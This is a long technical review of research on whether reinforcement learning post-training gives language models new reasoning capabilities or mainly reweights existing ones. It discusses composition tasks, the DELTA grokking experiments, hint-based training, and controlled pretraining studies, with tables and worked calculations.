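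Only about ten features near the model's output changed substantially during training. Those that became stronger respond to arithmetic signs, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step, while those that became weaker respond more to the people, objects and units in a problem. However, the dictionary misses about half of the variation in the model's internal activity, and the main measurements come from the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. Either limitation could hide a change in reasoning.

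The researchers then added the strengthened features to the base model's activity as it wrote, without training it. This adjustment, called steering, was the same for every token and every problem, so it couldn't contain any particular solution.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
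| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The percentages and error margins match a test of 120 problems. Reinforcement learning raised the number of correct, properly formatted answers from 6 to 21, but the number of correct answers in any format only from 33 to 37. Most of the measured gain therefore came from better formatting, and steering reproduced it. According to the paper's abstract, steering recovered around 80% of the gain. These scores imply slightly more than 100%, but the two figures are hard to tell apart with so few problems. Steering also depends on training, because the researchers needed the trained model to know which features to strengthen.

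The study's sampling test also suggests that the base model already had the skill. The base version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved all 29 newly solved GSM8K problems within 64 attempts. It rarely needed that many, with a pass@4 of 60% and a pass@16 of 91% on these problems.

After a further 2,000 training steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy counting answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and 98.3% of answers used the required format. The paper describes this run as continuing from an earlier plateau, but its reported starting scores are close to the base model's, so the gain may include the first stage of training. If this test also had 120 problems, the improvement is 13 problems, or about 1.8 standard errors in an unpaired comparison. This suggests that longer training modestly improved reasoning as well as formatting, but doesn't firmly establish it.

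The researchers also identified a group of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features changed it by less than one point. Strengthening the arithmetic features in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that reinforcement learning had added. The trained model kept these features active during an answer, whereas their activity faded in the base model. This suggests that part of what training changed is how the model works through an answer, which a constant adjustment can't reproduce.

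Chandak and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as a comparison. On GSM8K, examples in the prompt raised the base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, which is 97% of the gain it made through reinforcement learning, which brought it to 76.0%. On MATH-500, the harder benchmark, examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%. The examples therefore account for only 36% of the gain on MATH-500, leaving 16 of the 25 points unexplained.

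## Teaching tasks the base model cannot do

Outsiders rarely know which benchmark problems were in a base model's pretraining data. Some researchers therefore invent tasks that can't have been in that data, check that the model fails at them, and then train it. If the model succeeds afterwards, leaked test problems can't explain the gain. But an invented task can still consist of familiar parts, which causes most of the disagreement about these experiments.

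### Functions with meaningless names

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that each change a string of characters. They gave the functions meaningless names, so that a model could not guess from a name what the function does. The task is to predict the output. One of their problems composes three functions, meaning that each function works on the output of the one before:

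func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek")))

Here func_2 removes the vowels, which leaves "htk". Then func_14 doubles every character, giving "hhttkk", and func_10 alternates lower and upper case. The answer is "hHtTkK".

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. In the first, they showed the model the Python definition of one function at a time and had it work out the function's outputs. They kept about 116,000 correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on the shortened prompts and their answers, so that it had to learn what each function name meant. SFT on a model's own correct answers is called rejection fine-tuning (RFT).

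In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names and trained either by reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward or by further rounds of RFT. It trained on problems that composed functions from one part of the set and was tested on compositions of the rest, which it had learned individually but never practised composing.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
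|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| RFT on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two functions. But the skill weakens quickly as functions are added. If errors are independent, 64% accuracy on pairs implies 80% per function, so the model should solve 51% of three-function problems and 41% of four-function problems, well above the 15% it reached on the latter.

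Yuan and colleagues then gave the models up to about 1,000 attempts per problem. On problems with one or two functions, the first-stage model caught up with the one trained by reinforcement learning as attempts increased, as base models do on public benchmarks. On problems with five functions, the gap grew from 4 points with a single attempt to about 25 points, or about 64 of the 256 test problems. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such gains because they averaged over many problems that the base model could already solve.

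### Why the same problems taught less through imitation

RFT on pairs barely helped, even on new pairs. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) offers an explanation from a different task: RFT copies everything in a successful attempt, including its mistakes, whereas GRPO also learns from failed attempts.

Suppose that n of G rollouts on a problem succeed, and that some habit appears in a of the successes and b of the failures. Adding up the GRPO advantages of all the rollouts that contain the habit gives a total proportional to

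a/n − b/(G − n)

GRPO encourages a habit if it is more common among successes than among failures. If 4 of 16 rollouts succeed, and a habit appears in 2 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures, GRPO discourages the habit because it appears in 50% of successes but 75% of failures. RFT discards the 12 failures and trains the model to imitate the habit in the 2 successes that contain it.

Something similar may have happened with the string functions. Several of them leave many strings unchanged. For example, removing the vowels from "xbh" has no effect. A model that ignores the function in these cases still gets the right answer, and RFT then trains it to ignore functions. Yuan and colleagues also used different learning rates and batch sizes for the two methods, so the failures may not account for the whole difference.

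### A new skill or a restored habit

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a novel reasoning strategy that combines existing abilities to solve problems the model previously couldn't, and by that definition their model learned one. They borrow the idea from research on how people acquire skills, which treats combining known steps and making the combination routine as learning.

They support the claim by showing that the kinds of error changed. Another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, sorted the answers to three-function problems by type of error. Before the second stage, more than half of the answers ignored the composition and over 35% misread its structure. The pattern was much the same after RFT on pairs and after reinforcement learning on single functions. On the "htoek" problem, the RFT model only changed the case and answered "hToEk". The model trained on single functions left out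 the doubling and answered "hTk". After reinforcement learning on pairs, no answers ignored the composition, and the most common error, at 55%, was getting an individual function wrong.

The same evidence can be read more sceptically. The code in Llama's pretraining data surely contained many nested function calls. The first stage then trained the model on 116,000 answers that each applied one function and stopped. This may have suppressed an ability to work through nested calls, which the second stage restored. Researchers could check by testing the original Llama on compositions with the definitions in the prompt, or by telling the first-stage model to work outwards from the innermost function. If either version did well, Llama had the skill before reinforcement learning. Abdulsalam and colleagues object similarly that, in a large pretrained model, one can hardly distinguish learning to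 compose from amplifying patterns of composition learned in pretraining.

Improvements in single steps multiply over a chain, so a large gain on whole answers doesn't show whether the model learned a new capability. Here the repeated step is the decision to continue to the next function. A model that already sometimes continued could improve a lot on five-function problems by continuing more often, without learning a new step.

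To test whether the skill extends beyond strings, Yuan and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target (for example, making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 as 95 + 18 − 14). They fine-tuned a model on the basics of both tasks, then applied reinforcement learning only to the string task.

| Training | Accuracy on three-number Countdown |
|---|---|
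| Basics of both tasks | about 17% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on single string functions | about 20% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on single functions and pairs | 35% |

On four-number problems, the last model reached about 6% accuracy and the others were near zero. A model that had learned to compose string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely. The results rule out memorised string patterns as the explanation. They fit a general habit of finishing multi-step tasks at least as well as they fit a newly learned method. Accuracy on three-number problems was 17% before reinforcement learning, so these could already be solved some of the time.

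### Later experiments on composition

Yuan and colleagues' finding that practice on single skills isn't enough has held up fairly well. *OMEGA* (2025) had already trained models on pairs of mathematical skills in isolation. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed on problems that needed both, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to training that included no composed problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that training on individual skills did not reliably improve composition, although training on composed tasks improved the individual skills. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) removed 8 skills, a third of the total, from reinforcement learning. Restoring them as isolated exercises did little for deeper compositions, but restoring them inside composed examples recovered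 much of the performance.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can get a model to start combining skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought large gains when the SFT data included two-part chains, but none when it didn't, even though the model could solve the individual parts. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

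The difference may come from the problems used at the start of training. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, some of which their model already got right, so training had successes to reinforce. A model that has never chained two problems will rarely complete three to five in a row by accident, and GRPO gets no training signal when every attempt fails. Both experiments are consistent with the idea that reinforcement learning extends a composition skill that already works occasionally.

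*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary mathematics by joining two problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. Compared with training on the original problems, training on these pairs raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for one with 30 billion. The scores from training on the original problems are too high for the gain to show that the pairs expanded what the models can do.

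Composed solutions differ in shape as well as depth. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents Countdown solutions as trees, in which (a + b) × (c + d) is balanced and a − (b ÷ (c + d)) leans to the right. The trained models learned to produce tree shapes absent from training and to handle more numbers. They mastered shallow, balanced trees first and stayed unreliable on right-leaning ones of the same depth, whereas a model that had learned composition as one general rule should do equally well whichever way the tree leans.

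Abdulsalam and colleagues looked for new steps rather than new combinations of steps. Most of their work uses a small model pretrained from scratch, but they also trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. They first used SFT to teach the model to remove one gate at a time, with made-up symbols for the gates. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Some of the reinforcement learning problems were too long to solve one gate at a time within the output limit.

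At four levels of excess length, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 test circuits within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. Each of the trained model's successes used at least one valid shortcut that removed several gates in one step. One shortcut, replacing "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, had appeared in no demonstration, and no training problem had required it. The trained model applied it correctly on 7 of 9 circuits.

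This is better evidence than most that training produced a procedure, because the researchers could check every step against the rules. However, the starting model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, so with a higher limit it could probably have solved many of the longer ones the slow way. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data also presumably included the laws of Boolean logic in their usual symbols.

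### A language from a forgotten game

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which the base model had no successes. *RL Grokking Recipe* presents DELTA, a collection of programming problems in families that share a template. One group comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers replaced the game's pictures with a small programming language of their own and wrote new puzzles. A program can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and choose where to send the robot next.

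In the HAS family, the program must accept a robot if the robot's tape contains a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red (BRRR). Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each. If all 100 test problems got that many attempts, its average success rate was probably below 0.023%.

In one printed attempt at the BRRR problem, the base model correctly proposed a finite-state machine, a program that records how much of the sequence it has matched so far. But the machine rejected the robot at the first colour that didn't fit. It would reject BBRRR at the second B, even though BRRR starts there. The trained model's program treats that second B as a possible new start and carries on. The base model's attempt also omits the keyword that declares each node's type, so syntax may account for some of the failures.

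Recovering from a mismatch in this way is a textbook technique for searching text, and the base model could already identify which kind of machine to build. The algorithm was therefore almost certainly familiar to the model, even though the language was new. Training added the ability to write a correct version of the algorithm in that language, which the base model had done extremely rarely, if at all.

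### Partial credit, a plateau and a sudden rise

Ordinary GRPO made no progress on HAS, because without any successes the rewards in a group never differed.

Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit, setting each program's reward to the share of test cases it passed. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, when fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. They then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for roughly another 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The trained model reached 100% on the test problems.

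They call this grokking, meaning sudden generalisation after a long period without visible progress. They saw the same pattern with Nemotron-14B on HAS and with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on another Manufactoria family, where further training destroyed the gain.

A sudden rise doesn't require a sudden discovery. Suppose each successful rollout raises the model's success rate p by a fixed proportion. The number of successes per step is itself proportional to p, so for small p

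dp/dt = c·p²

where c is a constant and t counts steps. It takes 1/(2cp) steps to get from p to 2p, which means that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Growth of this kind looks flat for most of the run and then shoots up. With 48 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, the 450 steps also included about 345,000 rollouts, so even a success rate of 0.1% would have given the model about 345 correct programs to learn from. The late jump is mostly reweighting, therefore, and the better evidence for expansion comes earlier, when solutions went from practically absent to rare.

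Putting stored successful attempts back into later groups made the jump come sooner but slowed convergence afterward. Showing the model which tests its finished program had failed, and letting it continue writing, also made the jump come sooner. However, this made training less stable, and the model often kept the same wrong solution.

The method failed on PREPEND, which asks for a program that puts given colours at the front of the tape. Partial credit rose a little, but the full success rate stayed at zero. Programs in this language can add colours only at the end, so one solution is to add a marker and the new colours, then move the old colours from front to back, one at a time, until the marker reaches the front. A program that does only half of this probably passes few tests, so partial credit gives little guidance towards the rest.

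### Where the trained skill carries over

To test generalisation, Sun and colleagues used another part of DELTA, in which the model writes a Python program to predict the paths of objects bouncing inside polygons. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 6,000 basic problems, each with one complication, such as gravity or a rotating container. The base model could already solve some of them, so a pass-or-fail reward was enough for training. They then tested the trained model on three kinds of change to these problems.

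- Harder versions of the same problems. The model solved 70–85% of new basic problems, 50–75% at the next difficulty level, 15–50% at the one after, and under 10% at the level above that.
- Two complications at once, such as a container that moves while gravity acts. Success on several such combinations rose from near zero to 60–70%.
- Scenes of a different character, such as paths that repeat perfectly. Success stayed near zero.

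The second result appears to contradict that of Yuan and colleagues, whose model did not learn to compose functions when trained only on single ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining simulations mostly means merging pieces of code. Their model had also seen a vast amount of Python in pretraining, and Python programs commonly combine several features. It may therefore have needed to learn only the components.

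They take the third result as a sign that training did not lead to new kinds of solution, but the result may also have a simpler cause. A fully accurate simulation would predict a repeating path correctly without special insight, so failure on these scenes suggests that the model's programs were accurate only for the kinds of scene it had practised.

### What partial credit contributes

A critic of DELTA can object that reinforcement learning did not find the solution alone because the model needed partial credit, but this help was limited. The prompt included a working program for a much simpler task, but the researchers never showed the model one that solves HAS, and the model wrote every program it learned from. Partial credit used the same test cases as the pass-or-fail reward, but counted how many a program passed. With ten tests, the reward can take eleven values instead of two, so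 failed attempts can receive different rewards.

Those differences still carry information about the solution. A set of tests in which better programs pass more cases can lead a model to the answer, but someone has to design the tests that way. In PREPEND, passing more cases does not lead to a solution. The tests can also reward the wrong thing. If half of the tapes in HAS should be rejected, a program that rejects every robot earns half marks, which may be why partial credit alone stopped helping so early.

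The choice of practice problems can supply similar information. Instead of giving partial credit, Sun and colleagues trained the model on very simple families first and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. The model went on to master HAS after training on REGEX, in which the program checks whether a tape fits a pattern, but not after training on COMPR, in which the program reads the tape as a binary number and compares it with a threshold. Someone had to know, or find out by trial, that REGEX was the useful one.

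DELTA is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can expand what a model does at a practical budget when the reward distinguishes better failures from worse ones. It doesn't show that pass-or-fail rewards can do this from zero successes, because they failed to do so on HAS. Li and Liu would class the gain as discovery, because training kept partial progress that sampling alone would have wasted.

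### Starting from hints and partial solutions

Mathematics problems usually have no test cases for awarding partial credit, so several research groups instead make hard problems temporarily easier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) puts the beginning of a correct solution in the prompt and has the model finish it. A longer prefix makes success more likely, so its length controls the difficulty. The paper aims for a success rate near 50%, where rewards vary most across attempts at the same problem, and measures progress on new problems without a prefix.

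*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) works out when such help is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that an unaided rollout succeeds, and s the chance for a guided one after the unaided ones have failed. With K unaided and M guided rollouts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ · (1 − s)ᴹ

If all K + M rollouts are unaided, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ⁺ᴹ, so guiding some of them is better whenever s exceeds p. For example, if an unaided rollout succeeds 0.1% of the time (p) and a guided one 20% of the time (s), sixteen unaided rollouts have a 1.6% chance of at least one success, while eight unaided and eight guided rollouts have an 83% chance. In a controlled simulation, unguided GRPO learned the easy problems but made no progress on the hard ones.

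A model can come to depend on the help. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints for problems on which every rollout failed. It rejects hints that reveal the answer or key intermediate results, and it scores the rest partly on whether the learning carries over to the problem without a hint. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of that model add partial solutions to hard problems and withdraw them over time. At step t, the chance that a problem comes with a hint is

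p(t) = p(0) · exp(−γ · t · u)

where γ sets the speed and u is the problem's pass@k before reinforcement learning. If u is zero, p(t) never falls. Taken literally, the schedule withdraws hints from every problem except those that the model could not solve at the start, which are the ones that matter for a claim of expansion.

Whether success after guided training counts as expansion by reinforcement learning depends largely on the source of the guidance. The overview in *KnowRL* (2026) describes some methods that cut prefixes from existing solutions and others that take hints from stronger models such as GPT-4o. These methods bring in outside information, as SFT on worked solutions would, though in smaller amounts. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) finds that a fairly small set of correct solutions is enough to make problems trainable when the model almost never solves them on its own, and it argues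 for counting the computation used to collect those solutions.

The base model's probabilities can measure how much a supplied opening helps. If the model would write that opening, or an equivalent one, once in 1,000 attempts, supplying it provides about 10 bits of information and saves about 1,000 attempts, so the model could have found it through ordinary sampling. An opening it would write once in 10³⁰ attempts provides about 100 bits, and no feasible amount of sampling would replace it. Suppose the trained model later solves the problem unaided. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the first case counts as expansion only if the base model would also rarely have finished the solution from that opening. The second case counts regardless, but the missing idea came from whoever wrote the opening.

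## Controlling what pretraining contained

The experiments with invented tasks leave some doubt because outsiders cannot check what a public model's pretraining data contained. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) removed this doubt by training their own models from scratch. The models have the Qwen2.5 architecture but only 100 million parameters. All their training data, 10 billion tokens, consists of machine-generated arithmetic problems, so the researchers know exactly which kinds of problem were used to train each model at each stage.

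### Word problems built from graphs

Each problem begins as a graph whose nodes are quantities, such as the number of elephants in a zoo. Arrows show which quantities are used to calculate which others. The generator chooses the graph's shape, picks an arithmetic operation for each calculated quantity, fills in the starting numbers and calculates the rest. The number of operations sets the difficulty.

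A template then turns the graph into text about zoo animals, schools or film festivals. Because any graph can go with any template, the researchers can change the difficulty without changing the context, or the context without changing the difficulty. Here is one of their school problems in condensed form:

> Westhaven has 3 high schools, the same number of elementary schools, and 2 medical schools. Brightford has as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools in total. Evervale has twice as many medical schools as Brightford, and as many elementary schools as its own high schools and Westhaven's medical schools combined. Evervale has 22 schools in total. How many are high schools?

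Westhaven has 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 schools, so Brightford has 8 medical schools and Evervale has 16. If Evervale has x high schools, then x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22, so x = 2. The model has to supply the relation that a city's total is the sum of its three kinds of school, because it isn't in the text.

The training solutions define one quantity per step in a fixed format, so a program can turn a model's solution back into a graph and compare it with the original. A step passes if the model defines the right quantity, calculates it from the right inputs and gets the right value. An attempt succeeds only if every required step and the final answer pass, though extra steps don't count against it.

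This check rules out lucky answers without using a language model as judge, and it is stricter than a human marker would be. A model that wrote "3 elementary schools" for Westhaven without referring to the high schools would fail that step because the dependency is missing. Pass@k in this study therefore measures how often a model produces the reference solution, and a valid shortcut can count as a failure.

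### Headroom and difficulty

Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, it solved nearly all new problems in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. They then applied GRPO, using about 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. On harder problems, training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128, even in the 15-to-20 range, which neither pretraining nor this training had covered. The largest gain was 42%, apparently meaning percentage points. Rewards hardly rose when the training problems had 7 to 10 operations or 17 to 20.

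GRPO's dependence on differences within a group accounts for much of this. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of six rollouts, the number these researchers used, contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p⁶ − (1 − p)⁶

That is 97% at p = 0.5, but only 6% at p = 0.99 and 0.6% at p = 0.001, so the model learns almost nothing from problems that are much too easy or much too hard.

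Another experiment kept the reinforcement learning problems at 11 to 14 operations and varied how much of the pretraining data came from problems near the top of the 2-to-10-operation range. Including more of these problems in pretraining always improved the final model, but reinforcement learning added less once pretraining had covered them well. It added the most when they made up 20% of the pretraining data, raising pass@128 by more than 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. A large gain from reinforcement learning can therefore mean that pretraining included few of the harder problems, and the model with the largest gain may not be the best.

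Zhang and colleagues call these increases in pass@128 true capability gains, and they count as expansion at a budget of 128 attempts. But the harder problems only need more steps of the same kinds, so small improvements per step could produce the whole effect. If errors are independent, raising the success rate per step from 64% to 80% lifts pass@128 on a 17-step problem from about 6% to about 95%. The study's pass@k figures are consistent with either such a gain in reliability or a new way of organising long solutions.

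### How much pretraining a new context needs

The next experiment tests whether reinforcement learning can extend a skill to an unfamiliar context. The pretraining data included one context, A, at every difficulty from 2 to 20 operations, but included context B only in two-operation problems, which made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data. Reinforcement learning then used equal amounts of both contexts at every difficulty.

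With 0% or 0.1% exposure, the model failed to transfer its skill to context B. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs a "seed" from pretraining, but that the seed can be very simple examples.

In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 1% is 100 million tokens, or at least about 49,000 problems, since no problem exceeds 2,048 tokens. The true number is probably several times larger, because two-operation problems are short. The threshold could lie anywhere between 0.1% and 1%, and with only one corpus size, we can't tell whether the share or the absolute number of problems matters.

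Transfer also depends on what the pretraining examples contain. When context B made up 0.1% of pretraining and its examples had only two operations, the skill did not transfer well. In another run, context B had the same share but covered the full range of difficulty, and the skill transferred well even when reinforcement learning used no context B problems.

Transfer also depends on the reinforcement learning data. After 1% exposure to two-operation problems, there was little transfer when context B made up 0% or 1% of that data. Raising the share to 10% increased pass@128 on context B by more than 76 points, and larger shares added little. Performance on context A remained stable when all the reinforcement learning data came from context B.

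To test whether the model was copying or creating, the researchers compared the graphs of its correct context B solutions with graphs from context A. The graphs were very similar on short problems and less similar on long ones, which they interpret as novel reasoning. But their check accepts a solution only if it contains the problem's reference graph. If "correct" has that meaning here, the lower similarity is poor evidence of novel reasoning, because the problem already determined most of the solution's structure and long problems have more possible graphs.

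### Dividing compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. The model continues to predict the next token, but on a narrower selection of data that often includes a lot of worked reasoning. Zhang and colleagues used problems that mostly had 11 to 14 operations for both mid-training and reinforcement learning, and asked how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between the two stages.

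They measured compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. For each parameter and token, running the model forward costs about 2 FLOPs and the backward pass that computes an update costs 4, so ordinary training costs 6. In GRPO, generating the token costs 2, scoring it with the reference model for the KL penalty costs another 2, and the update costs 6. That makes 10, or 5/3 of ordinary training. For N problems with r rollouts of L tokens each, the equivalent number of training tokens is

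T = (5/3) · N · r · L

With r = 6 and L = 2,048, 100 steps of 1,024 problems come to about 2.1 billion tokens. The paper's appendix uses this figure, but the main text pairs 100 steps with 1 billion tokens of mid-training. If the main text is right, the run with reinforcement learning alone used about twice the compute of the run with mid-training alone.

The way of counting favours each side in different respects:

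- The formula charges every rollout for the full 2,048 tokens. If problem and answer together average 700, reinforcement learning pays for about three times the compute it uses.
- FLOPs leave out the slowness of generating text one token at a time, which works in favour of reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, also count FLOPs and warn that equal FLOPs need not take equal time. For one of their models, with just 50 million parameters, 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 GPU-hours.
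- Mid-training gets complete worked solutions, whereas reinforcement learning gets only a judgement on the final answer. A generator writes such solutions for free. For olympiad problems, somebody has to write them or obtain them from a stronger model, and the formula charges nothing for that.

Allocating 20% of the budget to reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations. An 80% share worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where a mixture of the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

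That advantage did not hold at every budget. With the equivalent of 4.2 billion tokens, the mixture with 80% reinforcement learning had the best pass@128 on the hardest problems. From 8.4 billion upward, reinforcement learning alone was best on that measure, although the mixture kept the highest pass@1. The base model could already solve some of the training problems, so reinforcement learning had correct solutions to reinforce and caught up after enough steps. In this setting, mid-training widened coverage sooner but was not necessary for widening it.

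### Rewarding the steps

Since the checker marks every step, the researchers could also use it during training. They combined the usual reward for the final answer, R_out, with the share of correct steps, R_pv:

R = α · R_out + (1 − α) · R_pv

At α = 0.2, an attempt with 12 of 15 steps correct earns 0.84 if the final answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. They also tried a strict version, which gives the reward for the final answer only if every step is correct.

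Rewarding steps raised pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4 to 5% and reduced structural errors such as missing dependencies. Some improvement was likely, because the new reward used the same criterion as the test. The gain in pass@1 may also come entirely from better selection. The mixed reward could still help with expansion, as partial credit did in DELTA, but it requires a reference solution for every training problem, which adds outside information that a final-answer reward doesn't.

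### Whether distance explains the disagreement

Zhang and colleagues argue that findings on public models conflict because the studies tested problems of different difficulty for the base model. Yue and colleagues used mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, and found that the base and trained models' scores converged at large k. ProRL and other papers that reported expanded capability used puzzles and synthetic tasks, where the base model often failed. In the controlled experiments, the same model and algorithm produced both patterns, depending on the difficulty of the problems.

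This shows that both findings can be right, but not that distance explains the difference between them. Yue and colleagues' own training run does not easily fit that explanation. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that a model fails at pass@1 but solves at pass@k. Omni-MATH should contain plenty of these, since the base model's score there rose so much with more attempts. Pass@256 also had room to rise by almost a third of the test problems, but it fell as training went on.

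One plausible reason is that an olympiad problem the model never solves may need an idea it lacks, whereas a 17-operation problem needs only a longer run of familiar steps. If so, what the model lacks matters as well as how far the problem is from the pretraining data. Distance also doesn't explain support loss. Pass@128 on easy problems stayed level in the synthetic experiments, while ProRL lost far more problems than it gained.

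The explanation can also become circular if people decide that a task was at the right difficulty only after training has worked. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) avoids this by measuring, before reinforcement learning, whether the model ever produces a full solution and whether it can perform each required operation in isolation. The task applies two operations to five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each problem chains two to four operations and uses both F and G.

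Qu gave three public models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters different supervised training, then applied the same GRPO procedure to each. Qu measured pass@64 on 150 new problems before and after this reinforcement learning.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 chains | 3.3% → 37.6% | 2.0% → 24.2% | 9.3% → 55.1% |
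| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50.0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 chains | 18.0% → 48.2% | 63.3% → 99.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
| F and G, then 300 chains | 89.3% → 100% | 98.7% → 99.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

Models trained on F and G performed each operation almost perfectly, but two of the three learned nothing from reinforcement learning until they had seen examples of chains. A hundred examples were enough. Gemma improved even though it had solved none of the test problems before reinforcement learning. According to the logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning therefore had successes to build on, but at about 1 in 20,000 attempts, they were too rare to show up in the test.

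The results support the idea that training must find occasional successes, but they give less support to the idea that the model must first master the separate skills. Models taught F and then 300 chains still failed nearly every isolated test of G, yet they used G correctly inside some chains and improved a lot. Qu concedes that the experiments do not show that testing individual skills predicts anything beyond what sampling full solutions shows.

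Occasional successes may not be enough for a model to learn the right method if it can succeed by guessing. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study a task in which a model starts somewhere on one of two chains and must name that chain's last point. Because there are only two possible answers, a model moving at random from a distant start is right about half the time. They prove, for a simplified one-layer model, that rewarding correct endings teaches it to follow the chain step by step if enough training examples start near the end. As the share of such examples approaches zero, learning becomes infeasible for long chains, even with exponentially many steps. When guessing is easy, the success rate alone is therefore not enough to match task difficulty to a model's ability.

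### Larger models and ordinary text

A 100-million-parameter model trained on one family of word problems, all solved in one format, is very different from a public language model. Several 2026 studies test parts of the account on a larger scale.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* is the closest in design, with models that learned from about 50 billion tokens of known, mostly ordinary text. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the training of a model with 1 billion parameters substantially increased what reinforcement learning later added on MATH, a set of competition problems. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters instead improved the base model but did not increase the gain from reinforcement learning. This result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that relevant pretraining is important, though easier problems may need little of it. After only 4 billion tokens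 of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, but some runs at that early stage did not improve.

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied public models of 3 to 24 billion parameters. Mid-training on about 27 billion tokens raised the average score of Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 11.2 to 29.5 on six benchmarks, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 41.8. Without mid-training, most models still scored near zero on AIME after reinforcement learning. But the researchers did not match the compute, so the mid-trained models were trained on about 27 billion more tokens, many of them step-by-step reasoning.

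Runwal and colleagues also report that Granite learned to solve programming problems that the mid-trained model had failed in all 16 attempts. They interpret this as an increase in the range of problems the model can solve. However, 16 failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 17%, and these problems were part of the training set.

Mid-training can help in ways other than giving a model more worked solutions. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports an average pass@64 of 48.1% after mid-training and reinforcement learning, compared with 44.2% after reinforcement learning alone. In *MidTool* (2026), which trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to use software tools, rewards during reinforcement learning ended up similar with and without mid-training. The mid-trained models still did better on other tool-use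 benchmarks, so models with similar training rewards can differ in what they learned.

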